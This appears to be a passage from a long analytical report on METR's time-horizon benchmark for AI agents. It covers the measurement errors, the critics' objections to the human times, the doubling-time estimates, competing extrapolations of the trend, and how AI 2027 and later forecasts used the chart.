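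Rerunning the same tests also changes the numbers. In January 2026, METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same TH1 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was 138 minutes, so Sonnet 4.5 went from just below GPT-5's estimate to just above it.

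### A handful of long tasks

The first suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, or about seven for each doubling of length. The leading models' horizons were in or near that range for most of 2025. If we ignore the weights METR gives to related tasks, a model that solved one more of the 14 would raise its horizon by roughly a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, and a model that solved two more would raise it by about 22%. GPT-5's lead over Sonnet 4.5 on the original software was 13%, equivalent to little more than one task.

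A model's horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting between two and four hours. Only six tasks were in that range, and most came from cybersecurity contests. With six tasks of another kind, its horizon might have been noticeably longer.

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 of its earlier models again, and these are some of the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

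| Model | TH1 | TH1.1, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

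(Some of the TH1 figures differ slightly from those METR first published.)

The larger task suite greatly narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5, mostly by lowering its upper end. But GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same, and Opus 4.5's horizon went from more than twice GPT-5's to about 1.5 times as long. A difference between one model's TH1 figure and another's TH1.1 figure may therefore mostly reflect the change of tasks. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, and thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

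METR has also timed people on few of the long tasks. In TH1, it had measured times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In TH1.1, it had measured times for five of 31 and estimated the rest. TH1.1 has 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in total. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 96 of them have lengths based on timed people, so about 40% of the lengths are estimates.

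### The regularization mistake

The correction that took Opus 4.6 from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours had nothing to do with the model or the tasks. When METR fitted each success curve, it had been choosing the values that maximised

C·L − b²

where L measures how well the curve matches the model's results, b is the steepness and C was set to 10. Subtracting b² is a form of regularization, a common technique that discourages extreme values when data are scarce. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow.

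For a very strong model, a curve that is too shallow gives too long a horizon. Most of the tasks are shorter than the model's horizon, so the data determine the left side of the curve but barely constrain the right. A curve that fits the left side but falls more slowly reaches 50% at a longer task length. On 3 March 2026, METR made the penalty on steep curves negligible by raising the fitting parameter C to 100,000. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons.

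In a note for METR later that month, Alexander Barry looked for other choices that could matter as much. In one test, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were now better. METR's formula assigns a very low probability to failures on very easy tasks, so a few of them force the whole curve to be shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

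Barry also tried other curves, left out the tasks that anyone can read online, and attempted to correct for errors in the human times. All of these figures describe the same model:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published | 14 h 30 min |
| After the regularization fix | 11 h 59 min |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
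| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The version that used the same steepness for every model predicted held-out results best, so METR's published figure for Opus 4.6 is probably too high. All six figures fall within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. Opus 4.6 is an extreme case because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

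A reasonable change of method can move a model's estimated time horizon outside METR's interval. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the fact that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Their estimates for some GPT-4-era models then fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, but their curves for the strongest models nearly matched METR's.

The 80% horizons are more disputed. Barry's alternatives mostly raised them, sometimes to double METR's figure. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, instead argues that METR overstates them by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's model also includes that variation, but it closely matches METR's curves for the strongest models, which suggests that a factor of ten is too much. Even so, the published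 80% figures are a less dependable guide to what an agent can do reliably than they appear to be.

### Saturation and TH2

By early 2026, the best models were solving too many of the tasks in TH1.1 for METR to measure them well. Opus 4.6 succeeded on about 98% of attempts at tasks shorter than four minutes and 94% at tasks of roughly 16 minutes to an hour. These results show that its horizon is well above an hour, but not how far above. In its February progress report, METR noted that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less.

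No task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours. The upper limit for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice that, so it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond anything METR tested. METR's May 2026 warning about this suite applies to all estimates above 16 hours. A model above 16 hours is clearly stronger than the models of 2025, but the chart can't show whether a model at 20 hours is better than one at 17.

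Longer tasks would help, but they are hard to make. Each has to be self-contained and have a clear way to score the result, and few kinds of work lasting several weeks meet both conditions. Someone also has to do each task to find out how long it takes. METR's staff had already spent several person-years on the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that set was still incomplete. METR and Epoch AI developed a set of much longer programming tasks called MirrorCode, but these were less like the tasks in METR's existing suite, and models had partly saturated the new set before it was finished.

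In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian wrote that it seemed difficult to extend the measurement beyond 30 hours. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues did so with TH2. Newsroom America reported that TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The new tasks let METR distinguish between models that TH1.1 could not separate.

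Numbers above 16 hours can still be imprecise even with a higher ceiling. If METR has to estimate how long the new tasks take people, errors in those estimates will directly affect the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also warned that difficulty may not keep rising with task length in the same way. If 40-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 20-hour ones, a small improvement could move a model's horizon from 20 hours to 40.

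### Witkin's case against the human times

Critics have objected most strongly to the times on the vertical axis. Witkin calculates that METR used 286 successful timings for 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and fewer for the hard ones. METR recruited 140 people for HCAST, mostly through its staff's contacts, and they attempted about four tasks each, so the timings aren't independent.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. METR gave anyone who succeeded a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person got the full rate times that average.

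Witkin considers the bonuses too weak. For example, suppose three people earning $80 an hour attempt a task that takes two hours on average, and the fastest gets an extra $160. If each has an equal chance of winning, the bonus is worth about $53 to each of them on average, while working another hour earns $80. This assumes they have no better use for the hour. Someone who could spend it on another task at the same pay gains nothing by working slowly. METR also monitored people closely while they worked. The pay scheme may have lengthened the times, but nobody has measured by how much.

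METR's method of averaging has the opposite effect on the times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could drop tasks if they were making no progress, and that METR mostly cut them off at eight hours. METR then averaged only the successes. If two people finish a task in five and seven hours, and a third would have needed 12 but gives up, the task counts as about six hours long. METR acknowledges that this makes the recorded lengths too short. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

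Finally, Witkin correctly notes that METR's confidence intervals leave out error in the human times. The bootstrap draws different tasks, but a task METR recorded as five hours long stays five hours long in every draw. Witkin expects intervals for the human times to be enormous, and thinks no one could calculate proper ones from such a biased sample.

The errors for a single task are large. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of about four. For an average of three timings, the factor would be about 1.8. But a horizon depends on many tasks, and some of their errors cancel out. When ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, the models' intervals became only 14% wider.

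Random errors in the task lengths do not cancel completely. Some of the tasks that METR lists as the longest are there only because the person doing them was slow or the estimate was too high, which makes the horizons of the strongest models too long. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, saw how far the horizons rose, and worked backwards to what they would be with no error. This shortened the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% and made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. The method is very uncertain. In some simulations the extra error made no difference, and in others it more than doubled the horizon.

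More timings from the same kind of people would not fix a systematic error, such as one caused by how METR recruits or pays them. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction is a reasonable guide to how large that error could be. This possible error is the main reason not to treat any horizon as exact, and Witkin's criticism of individual figures largely holds because of it.

### Public tasks and gaming the chart

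Models might also have seen some of the answers in training. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the first suite. Eleven contained tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. If models had memorized solutions, some of their apparent progress would not reflect ability.

Barry checked this on TH1.1, in which about 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving out the public tasks usually changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, and sometimes raised it. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. On four of RE-Bench's machine-learning problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt on three of them and in 86% on the fourth.

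Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench ones. The model also does well on other problems where the aim is to make something run faster or score higher, so the improvement is probably real. But a few tasks accounted for nearly five hours of its horizon.

A company could game the chart without having the tasks. METR's paper on HCAST describes the topic of each task, and many of those lasting a few hours involve machine learning or cybersecurity contests. A company could pay for a lot of similar training material. Only 14 tasks take between one and four hours, so a few extra successes would put it ahead of its rivals. It could also do this unintentionally, since companies already want to sell models that are good at this kind of work.

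The possibility that companies game the chart is a good reason to distrust a narrow lead, but it is a much weaker objection to the long-run trend. METR's first chart showed time horizons doubling every seven months across models that several companies had released since 2019, before there was a chart to game. For gaming alone to explain the later growth, companies would have had to keep finding larger and larger gains unrelated to real improvement.

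Defenders of METR also point to the similar growth it found in mathematics and other fields. In the comments on the essay at Transformer, Witkin replied that those benchmarks have the same faults: many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. This is a reasonable objection, because tests that share a fault don't independently confirm each other. But if training on such tasks makes models much better at them, the trend on those tasks is still real, and Witkin's objection is mainly a reason to question how far that trend extends to ordinary work.

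### Why the slope is more secure

An error large enough to invalidate a comparison between two models can make little difference to the growth rate over several years. From GPT-3's 8.9 seconds in May 2020 to Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, the horizon doubled almost 11 times in 66 months, or once every six months. The top of Opus 4.5's interval is eleven times the bottom, but the doubling time would only change from about five months if the true horizon were at the top to just under seven if it were at the bottom.

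Witkin argues that specialists would save the most time on long tasks, which would reduce the slope. In Witkin's example, a specialist would take one hour on Opus 4.5's five-hour tasks. If tasks lasting a few seconds took as long as before, growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time between the same two models would be 7.7 months instead of six.

The doubling time also held steady in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The one bias left untested would work in the opposite direction to Witkin's. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short compared with the others, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

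METR's formula only converts results into hours, and METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves. The formula therefore doesn't produce the straight line by itself, though some critics suspect it does. Someone can roughly reproduce the trend from each model's overall success rate, without knowing which tasks it solved. But if companies had taken twice as long to achieve each improvement, the same formula would have given a doubling time twice as long.

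Nguyen and Fithian found further support for the trend. Their model estimates horizons and also gives each AI an ability score based on its results across the whole task suite. After they rescaled them to match the chart, the scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. So METR's points track general ability on its tasks very closely, even where the conversion into human hours is doubtful.

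The long-run slope is secure because it covers many models and many doublings, but a rate taken from only two recent models is less so. METR's central TH1 estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 imply slightly more than one doubling in less than four months, while the lower limit for Opus 4.5 would mean no growth.

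## What happens when the line is extended into the future

In METR's first paper, Kwa and colleagues extended the line to estimate when agents would reach a time horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. They chose a month for two reasons. Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts on month-long work would also be able to write large applications, found startups and make new scientific discoveries. New employees also take about a month to become useful, so an agent with that time horizon might be able to learn a job the way a new hire does.

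Kwa and colleagues' simple extrapolation puts the date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Elsewhere in the paper they give a narrower 80% interval, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. To get it, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times for each source of error they considered, such as the choice of tasks or mistakes in the human times, and extended the line each time. The interval accounts for measurement error but assumes that the trend continues. They write that it leaves out most of their uncertainty, because the trend may change and test tasks may be a poor guide to real work.

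### Five years or a decade

METR's summary of the projection circulates in two versions. Both predict agents that can do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Kwa and colleagues expect this "in under five years" in the version in METR's Substack newsletter, while West (2025) wrote "in under a decade" in an announcement on a discussion forum. West, one of the paper's two lead authors, posted the announcement on 19 March 2025, the day METR released the chart, so the longer period was not a later change in response to critics or new results. METR doesn't appear to have explained why the versions differ or which one it wrote first.

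The paper's abstract says "within 5 years", while the caption under its chart says "under a decade" and explicitly allows for a tenfold error. The periods probably differ because the abstract makes no such allowance. At a doubling every seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon would reach a 40-hour week by spring 2028 and a month by mid-2029, both within five years. If METR had overstated every horizon tenfold, each date would be almost two years later, and the horizon would reach a month in 2031.

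### How much the slope matters

If the time horizon is now h and doubles every D months, the wait until it reaches H is

months = D · log₂(H / h)

Going from the 50 minutes in the original paper's abstract to 167 hours is a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. The table shows when the horizon would reach a month at three doubling times, starting either from that figure or from the roughly 12 hours METR later measured for Claude Opus 4.6:

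| Doubling time | Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025 | Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | August 2029 | April 2028 |
| 4 months | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| 3.6 months | June 2027 | March 2027 |

An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, while an error in the starting horizon shifts the date by a fixed number of doublings. That shift still matters when the starting horizon is as uncertain as Opus 4.6's. If that model's true horizon was 66 hours, the top of its confidence interval, a doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the horizon to one month by about the end of June 2026. If it was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, the date would be August 2027.

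In the launch post, Kwa and colleagues were fairly confident only that the horizon doubles between one and four times a year. At four doublings a year, a 50-minute horizon reaches one month in January 2027. At one doubling a year, it gets there in autumn 2032. Anyone who quotes a single date has therefore assumed a particular growth rate, often without saying so.

### From seven months to 3.6

Errors in the human times barely change the doubling time, as ErnestScribbler found, but the choice of models and tasks can halve it. METR has published all of these estimates:

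| Published | Models included | Tasks | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | TH1 | 212 days (171 to 249) |
| Conference version, 2025 | since 2019 | TH1 | 207 days (166 to 240) |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | TH1 | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
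| January 2026 | since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days |

The start date of the fitted line matters because growth was uneven. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling every 6.7 months on average. Growth then slowed, and GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, reached only 9.2 minutes, less than one doubling. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. Starting the line in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out the slow period but keeps the fast one.

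The fast period began with OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. This is a reason to treat 2024 as a real change rather than just a convenient starting point. But the fast period may also be partly a catch-up after a slow year, which would make it a weaker guide to the years ahead.

The slope of the line also depends on the tasks. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the measured horizons of the oldest models fell and those of the newest rose, which made the line steeper. For the same set of models, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 5.6 months on the old tasks and 5.0 on the new ones. METR also fitted a line back to 2019, using old scores for the earliest models because it had not retested them. The doubling time on that line stayed at 196 days.

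Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from models crossing the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes. But growth stayed fast beyond that stretch, with the horizon doubling every four months from o1 (39 minutes) to Opus 4.5 (4 hours 49 minutes).

METR's estimates of how long the longest tasks take are another weak point. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the acceleration in 2025. If the estimates made the newest horizons twice as long as they should be, one of the roughly eight doublings during 2024 and 2025 would disappear, and the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 102.

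When Kinniment and colleagues published TH2 in November 2026, The Information reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is close to the 109 days METR had found in January for models since 2024 on its first task suite, but longer than the 89 days on TH1.1. The task suites differ, so the new figure doesn't prove that growth slowed in 2026, but it isn't evidence that growth sped up again after the change in 2024 either.

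### Why METR fits an exponential

METR rejects a straight line and a hyperbola because they fit the data poorly. It rejects a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so when the data come only from that part, small differences between the points can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

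This is a sensible reason not to publish a ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists. If the early parts of the two curves look the same, the data can't rule out a logistic curve that starts to bend next year.

The exponential trend also has some support from outside the chart. Companies' training compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, close to the long-run growth in the time horizon, so steady progress may reflect steadily growing inputs. If so, the trend should change when growth in those inputs changes. Kwa and colleagues expected slower growth in compute to slow the trend, though better algorithms would partly offset this. They thought training models to act as agents and automating AI research were more likely to speed it up.

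### Faster than exponential

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in March 2025, in response to the chart, that each doubling should take less time than the last, perhaps 10% less. In a comment reposted under the announcement by West, he asks readers to imagine an AI that almost always completes tasks that take people ten years but can't do tasks that take 160. It seems odd to him that such an AI would need four more doublings to do the longer tasks. He argues that at some point it would have every skill that long projects need, and its time horizon would have no limit.

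Kokotajlo also suggests how this could happen. An AI that fails beyond a certain task length must lack some skill that matters for longer tasks. Far fewer skills separate a one-day task from a ten-day task than separate a six-minute task from a one-hour task. If AI acquires missing skills at a steady rate, each doubling of the horizon requires fewer new skills than the last and so takes less time.

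If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

months = D · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, all the doublings together take no more than ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025 with a first doubling of seven months, the horizon would reach a month in May 2028 and become infinite at the end of 2030. With a first doubling of four months, it would reach a month at the end of 2026 and become infinite in June 2028. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's own quick calculation gave AGI in 2028.

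In the note for METR, Kwa agrees that there is a good argument for an infinite horizon, and thus for growth that eventually speeds up. But the argument doesn't show when growth would speed up. If that only happens at horizons of several months, the path to a one-month horizon is unaffected. The last few skills could also be the hardest to train, since each attempt at months of work takes a long time and gives the AI little feedback along the way. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on exactly how growth speeds up, and that there is little data on this.

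Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2025 that general skills were unlikely to make doublings much faster before agents could do month-long tasks 80% of the time. Greenblatt thought that people doing projects of a few months already use the skills that several-year projects need, but that people doing projects of a day or a week do not. AI, Greenblatt thought, would probably become general at even longer tasks. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that this effect would make doublings twice as fast on average before agents reached the month-long mark, and put Kokotajlo's estimate at about 35%.

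The estimates since 2024 don't settle whether the trend is superexponential. Doublings have become faster, as Kokotajlo expected, but a one-time switch to a faster exponential trend would look much the same. On a superexponential curve, the doubling time would keep shrinking, and a figure of 3.6 months in late 2026 is not clear evidence of that.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could also accelerate because AI does more of the work of improving AI. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, for which it had access to internal data. According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as before, and that automation by AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted. METR measured the rate of improvement with an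 internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the logarithm of the time horizon keeps rising in step with that index, improving twice as fast would halve the time horizon's doubling time.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, infers that AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities depend on the compute a company trains with and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress takes algorithmic progress that is two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on experiments as well as on labor. In the simple model Cotra uses, it is proportional to

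√(labor × compute for experiments)

Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra's estimate for late 2026 is about ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But under the same model, it might not compound. Ideas get harder to find, so labor has to keep growing faster than it used to just to hold progress at the new speed. If AI's contribution grows only fast enough to make up for that, the chart would show a steeper straight line rather than an upward curve. METR can't publish much of the evidence that would help distinguish the two, because Anthropic redacted it.

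### Leveling off

The most detailed case that the line will flatten comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February. They fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 leading models:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway up the curve, and then slows. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past.

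The curve is usually within about five minutes of METR's horizons. But it minimizes errors in minutes, so the last few models determine it almost entirely. An error of ten seconds in GPT-2's horizon has almost no effect on the fit, although it would be more than two doublings on METR's logarithmic axis. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this means their curve and METR's are not directly comparable, and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one.

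New models soon passed the sigmoid's ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, which here was June 2025. The best horizon at that time was between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 138, so the ceiling was roughly three to four and a half hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.5, which METR had measured in December but which is not among the 15 models, was above the ceiling. For Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, even the bottom of the confidence interval was above it.

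Their second argument is harder to dismiss. They split a model's ability into a base, which comes from more data and larger models, and a gain from training it to reason:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Several technologies that each follow a sigmoid can multiply together into growth that looks exponential for years, if each starts to improve as the previous one levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that this kind of growth slows as each technology saturates and stops after the last one does. On their reading, anyone who extends METR's line is counting on new breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

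Their fit puts the inflection points at November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. Since neither part can more than double after its inflection point, the horizon could never reach four times its June 2026 level. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach that level by January 2027. Someone could then defend the general idea by adding another technology to the formula, but the formula would no longer predict when growth stops.

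The horizon's recent growth may also depend on a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that cannot last. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold while only about doubling its total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. Some forecasters therefore expected the horizon to return to its older, slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Growth in total compute may slow as well, because a few more years of increases at the current rate would cost trillions of dollars.

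The line could also bend at a certain task length instead of a certain date. In the discussion under the announcement, West played down the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons, saying that the 80% horizon lags by only about a year. David Mathers pointed out that this assumes both lines continue. The 80% horizon has to pass through more task lengths to reach a month, and the tasks at the end are very different from those at the start. If the trend breaks before then, the 80% horizon might never reach a month. West accepted the possibility but guessed that any break would be upward.

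### What a year-long task would be

Even a correct extrapolation can give a number that is hard to interpret. Every task in METR's suite is self-contained, and the person or agent works on it alone, but most projects that take people months involve colleagues, managers and customers. In the note for METR, Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace someone on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job with no feedback. METR has no tasks in which an agent exchanges messages with a person over time, so its data can't show which is true.

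Cotra raises a different problem, which is that longer projects are usually easier to divide. In a month-long project to build a shop's website, one person can build the checkout while another builds the page for managing stock. Projects that take years of labor almost always consist of smaller pieces. A mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture may be doing a single year-long task, but few software projects are like that.

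METR's definition excludes work that people can easily split up, so few tasks of a year or more may be left to measure. The exclusion also means an agent might not need a one-year horizon to do a one-year project. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might plan and assign the work while others did the pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people rely on an understanding of the whole project that they never write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than a human team would.

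The time horizon also depends heavily on how precisely the work is specified. Cotra notes that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. In March 2026, when METR's best estimate of the horizon was 12 hours, Cotra thought it was more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks like these.

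Cunningham has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a large team needs, instead of how long one person would take. Models would then get no credit for work that is long only because there is a lot of it, since a team finishes such work quickly. The axis would be much harder to calibrate, because METR would have to time teams when it has struggled to time individuals. A one-month horizon in team time would also mean something quite different from the 167 hours in METR's projection.

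### Forecasts against results

Time horizons have so far grown faster than METR's long-run trend. At a doubling every seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025 would have grown to about three hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was four times that, which put it 14 months ahead of the trend. Kwa's January 2026 forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030 is based on extending the long-run trend, not on the newest model.

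Greenblatt's forecasts were first too high and then too low. Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought there were fairly good reasons to expect very rapid progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by the summer. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August. Greenblatt then lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Opus 4.6 was above that path within six months. On TH1.1, where GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes, the forecast path would have reached about seven and a half hours by then. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, though its interval is wide enough to include the forecast.

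In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which also turned out to be cautious. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, the older trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 to allow for faster recent growth, which implies a doubling about every six months. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. By 5 March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably.

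Cotra's new guess was that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026 on tasks like METR's. Growing from 12 hours to 100 in under 11 months requires a doubling every three and a half months, almost exactly the pace The Information reported in November. The reported pace gives little support to forecasters who expected a return to seven-month doublings. However, a recent slowdown would be slow to show up in a rate fitted over a long period, and some of those forecasters had predicted the return for 2027.

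Forecasts of the test results have mostly been too low since late 2025. Naam compared forecasts against OpenAI's internal data and found that those treating the test results as a measure of everyday work were too high.

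## How AI 2027 and later forecasts used the chart

On 3 April 2025, two weeks after METR released its chart, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how AI might develop between 2025 and the end of 2027. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI that writes code better than its best engineers. The AI speeds up the company's research, and superintelligence follows within the year. The story has two endings, one in which development slows down and one in which the race continues.

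The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to get that far, but they gave it no better than even odds of happening by then. Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he gave it a 50% chance, was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2030. In November 2025 they added a note to the website to clarify this.

### Views formed before the chart

Critics have accused AI 2027 of relying too heavily on straight lines on graphs. The AI Futures Project may have encouraged the idea that the date came from METR's chart in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post explaining how it used METR's data. In the post, the group describes a simulation based on METR's trend that peaked around 2027, and jokes that it named the scenario after that year because its other methods peaked there too.

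Kokotajlo told a reader that the graph had not caused the authors' timelines, because they had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published it. This is easy to believe, since they wrote the story one period at a time, threw away a complete version and started again, which would have been hard to do in the two weeks between the graph's publication and the story's.

METR's data may have indirectly helped push Kokotajlo's forecast later. Lifland has said that the project's timelines model, which used the data, was a significant reason Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028.

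### Extending the time horizon

METR's trend did play a large part in the research published with the scenario. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". Nikola Jurkovic worked at METR. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The simpler of the paper's two methods, time-horizon extension, estimates when METR's trend will reach the level a superhuman coder needs.

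The calculation starts from 15 minutes, METR's 80% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Jurkovic also required the AI to work at least as quickly and cheaply as a person, which METR does not. (The AI Futures Project told its blog readers that the average human determines a task's length, but METR times skilled people.)

Each forecaster then guessed how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and were timed on the best engineers. Because METR's tests differ from those conditions, he raised the requirement on METR's scale to ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The interval is so wide because he was unsure how to convert test results into real work.

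Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the faster rate since 2024, which was estimated from only a few models. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would stay exponential, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

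The central estimates lead to these dates, before any allowance for cost or for AI's help with research:

| | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Required 80% time horizon | 1.5 months | 10 years |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Date if every doubling takes 7 months | January 2031 | September 2034 |
| Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
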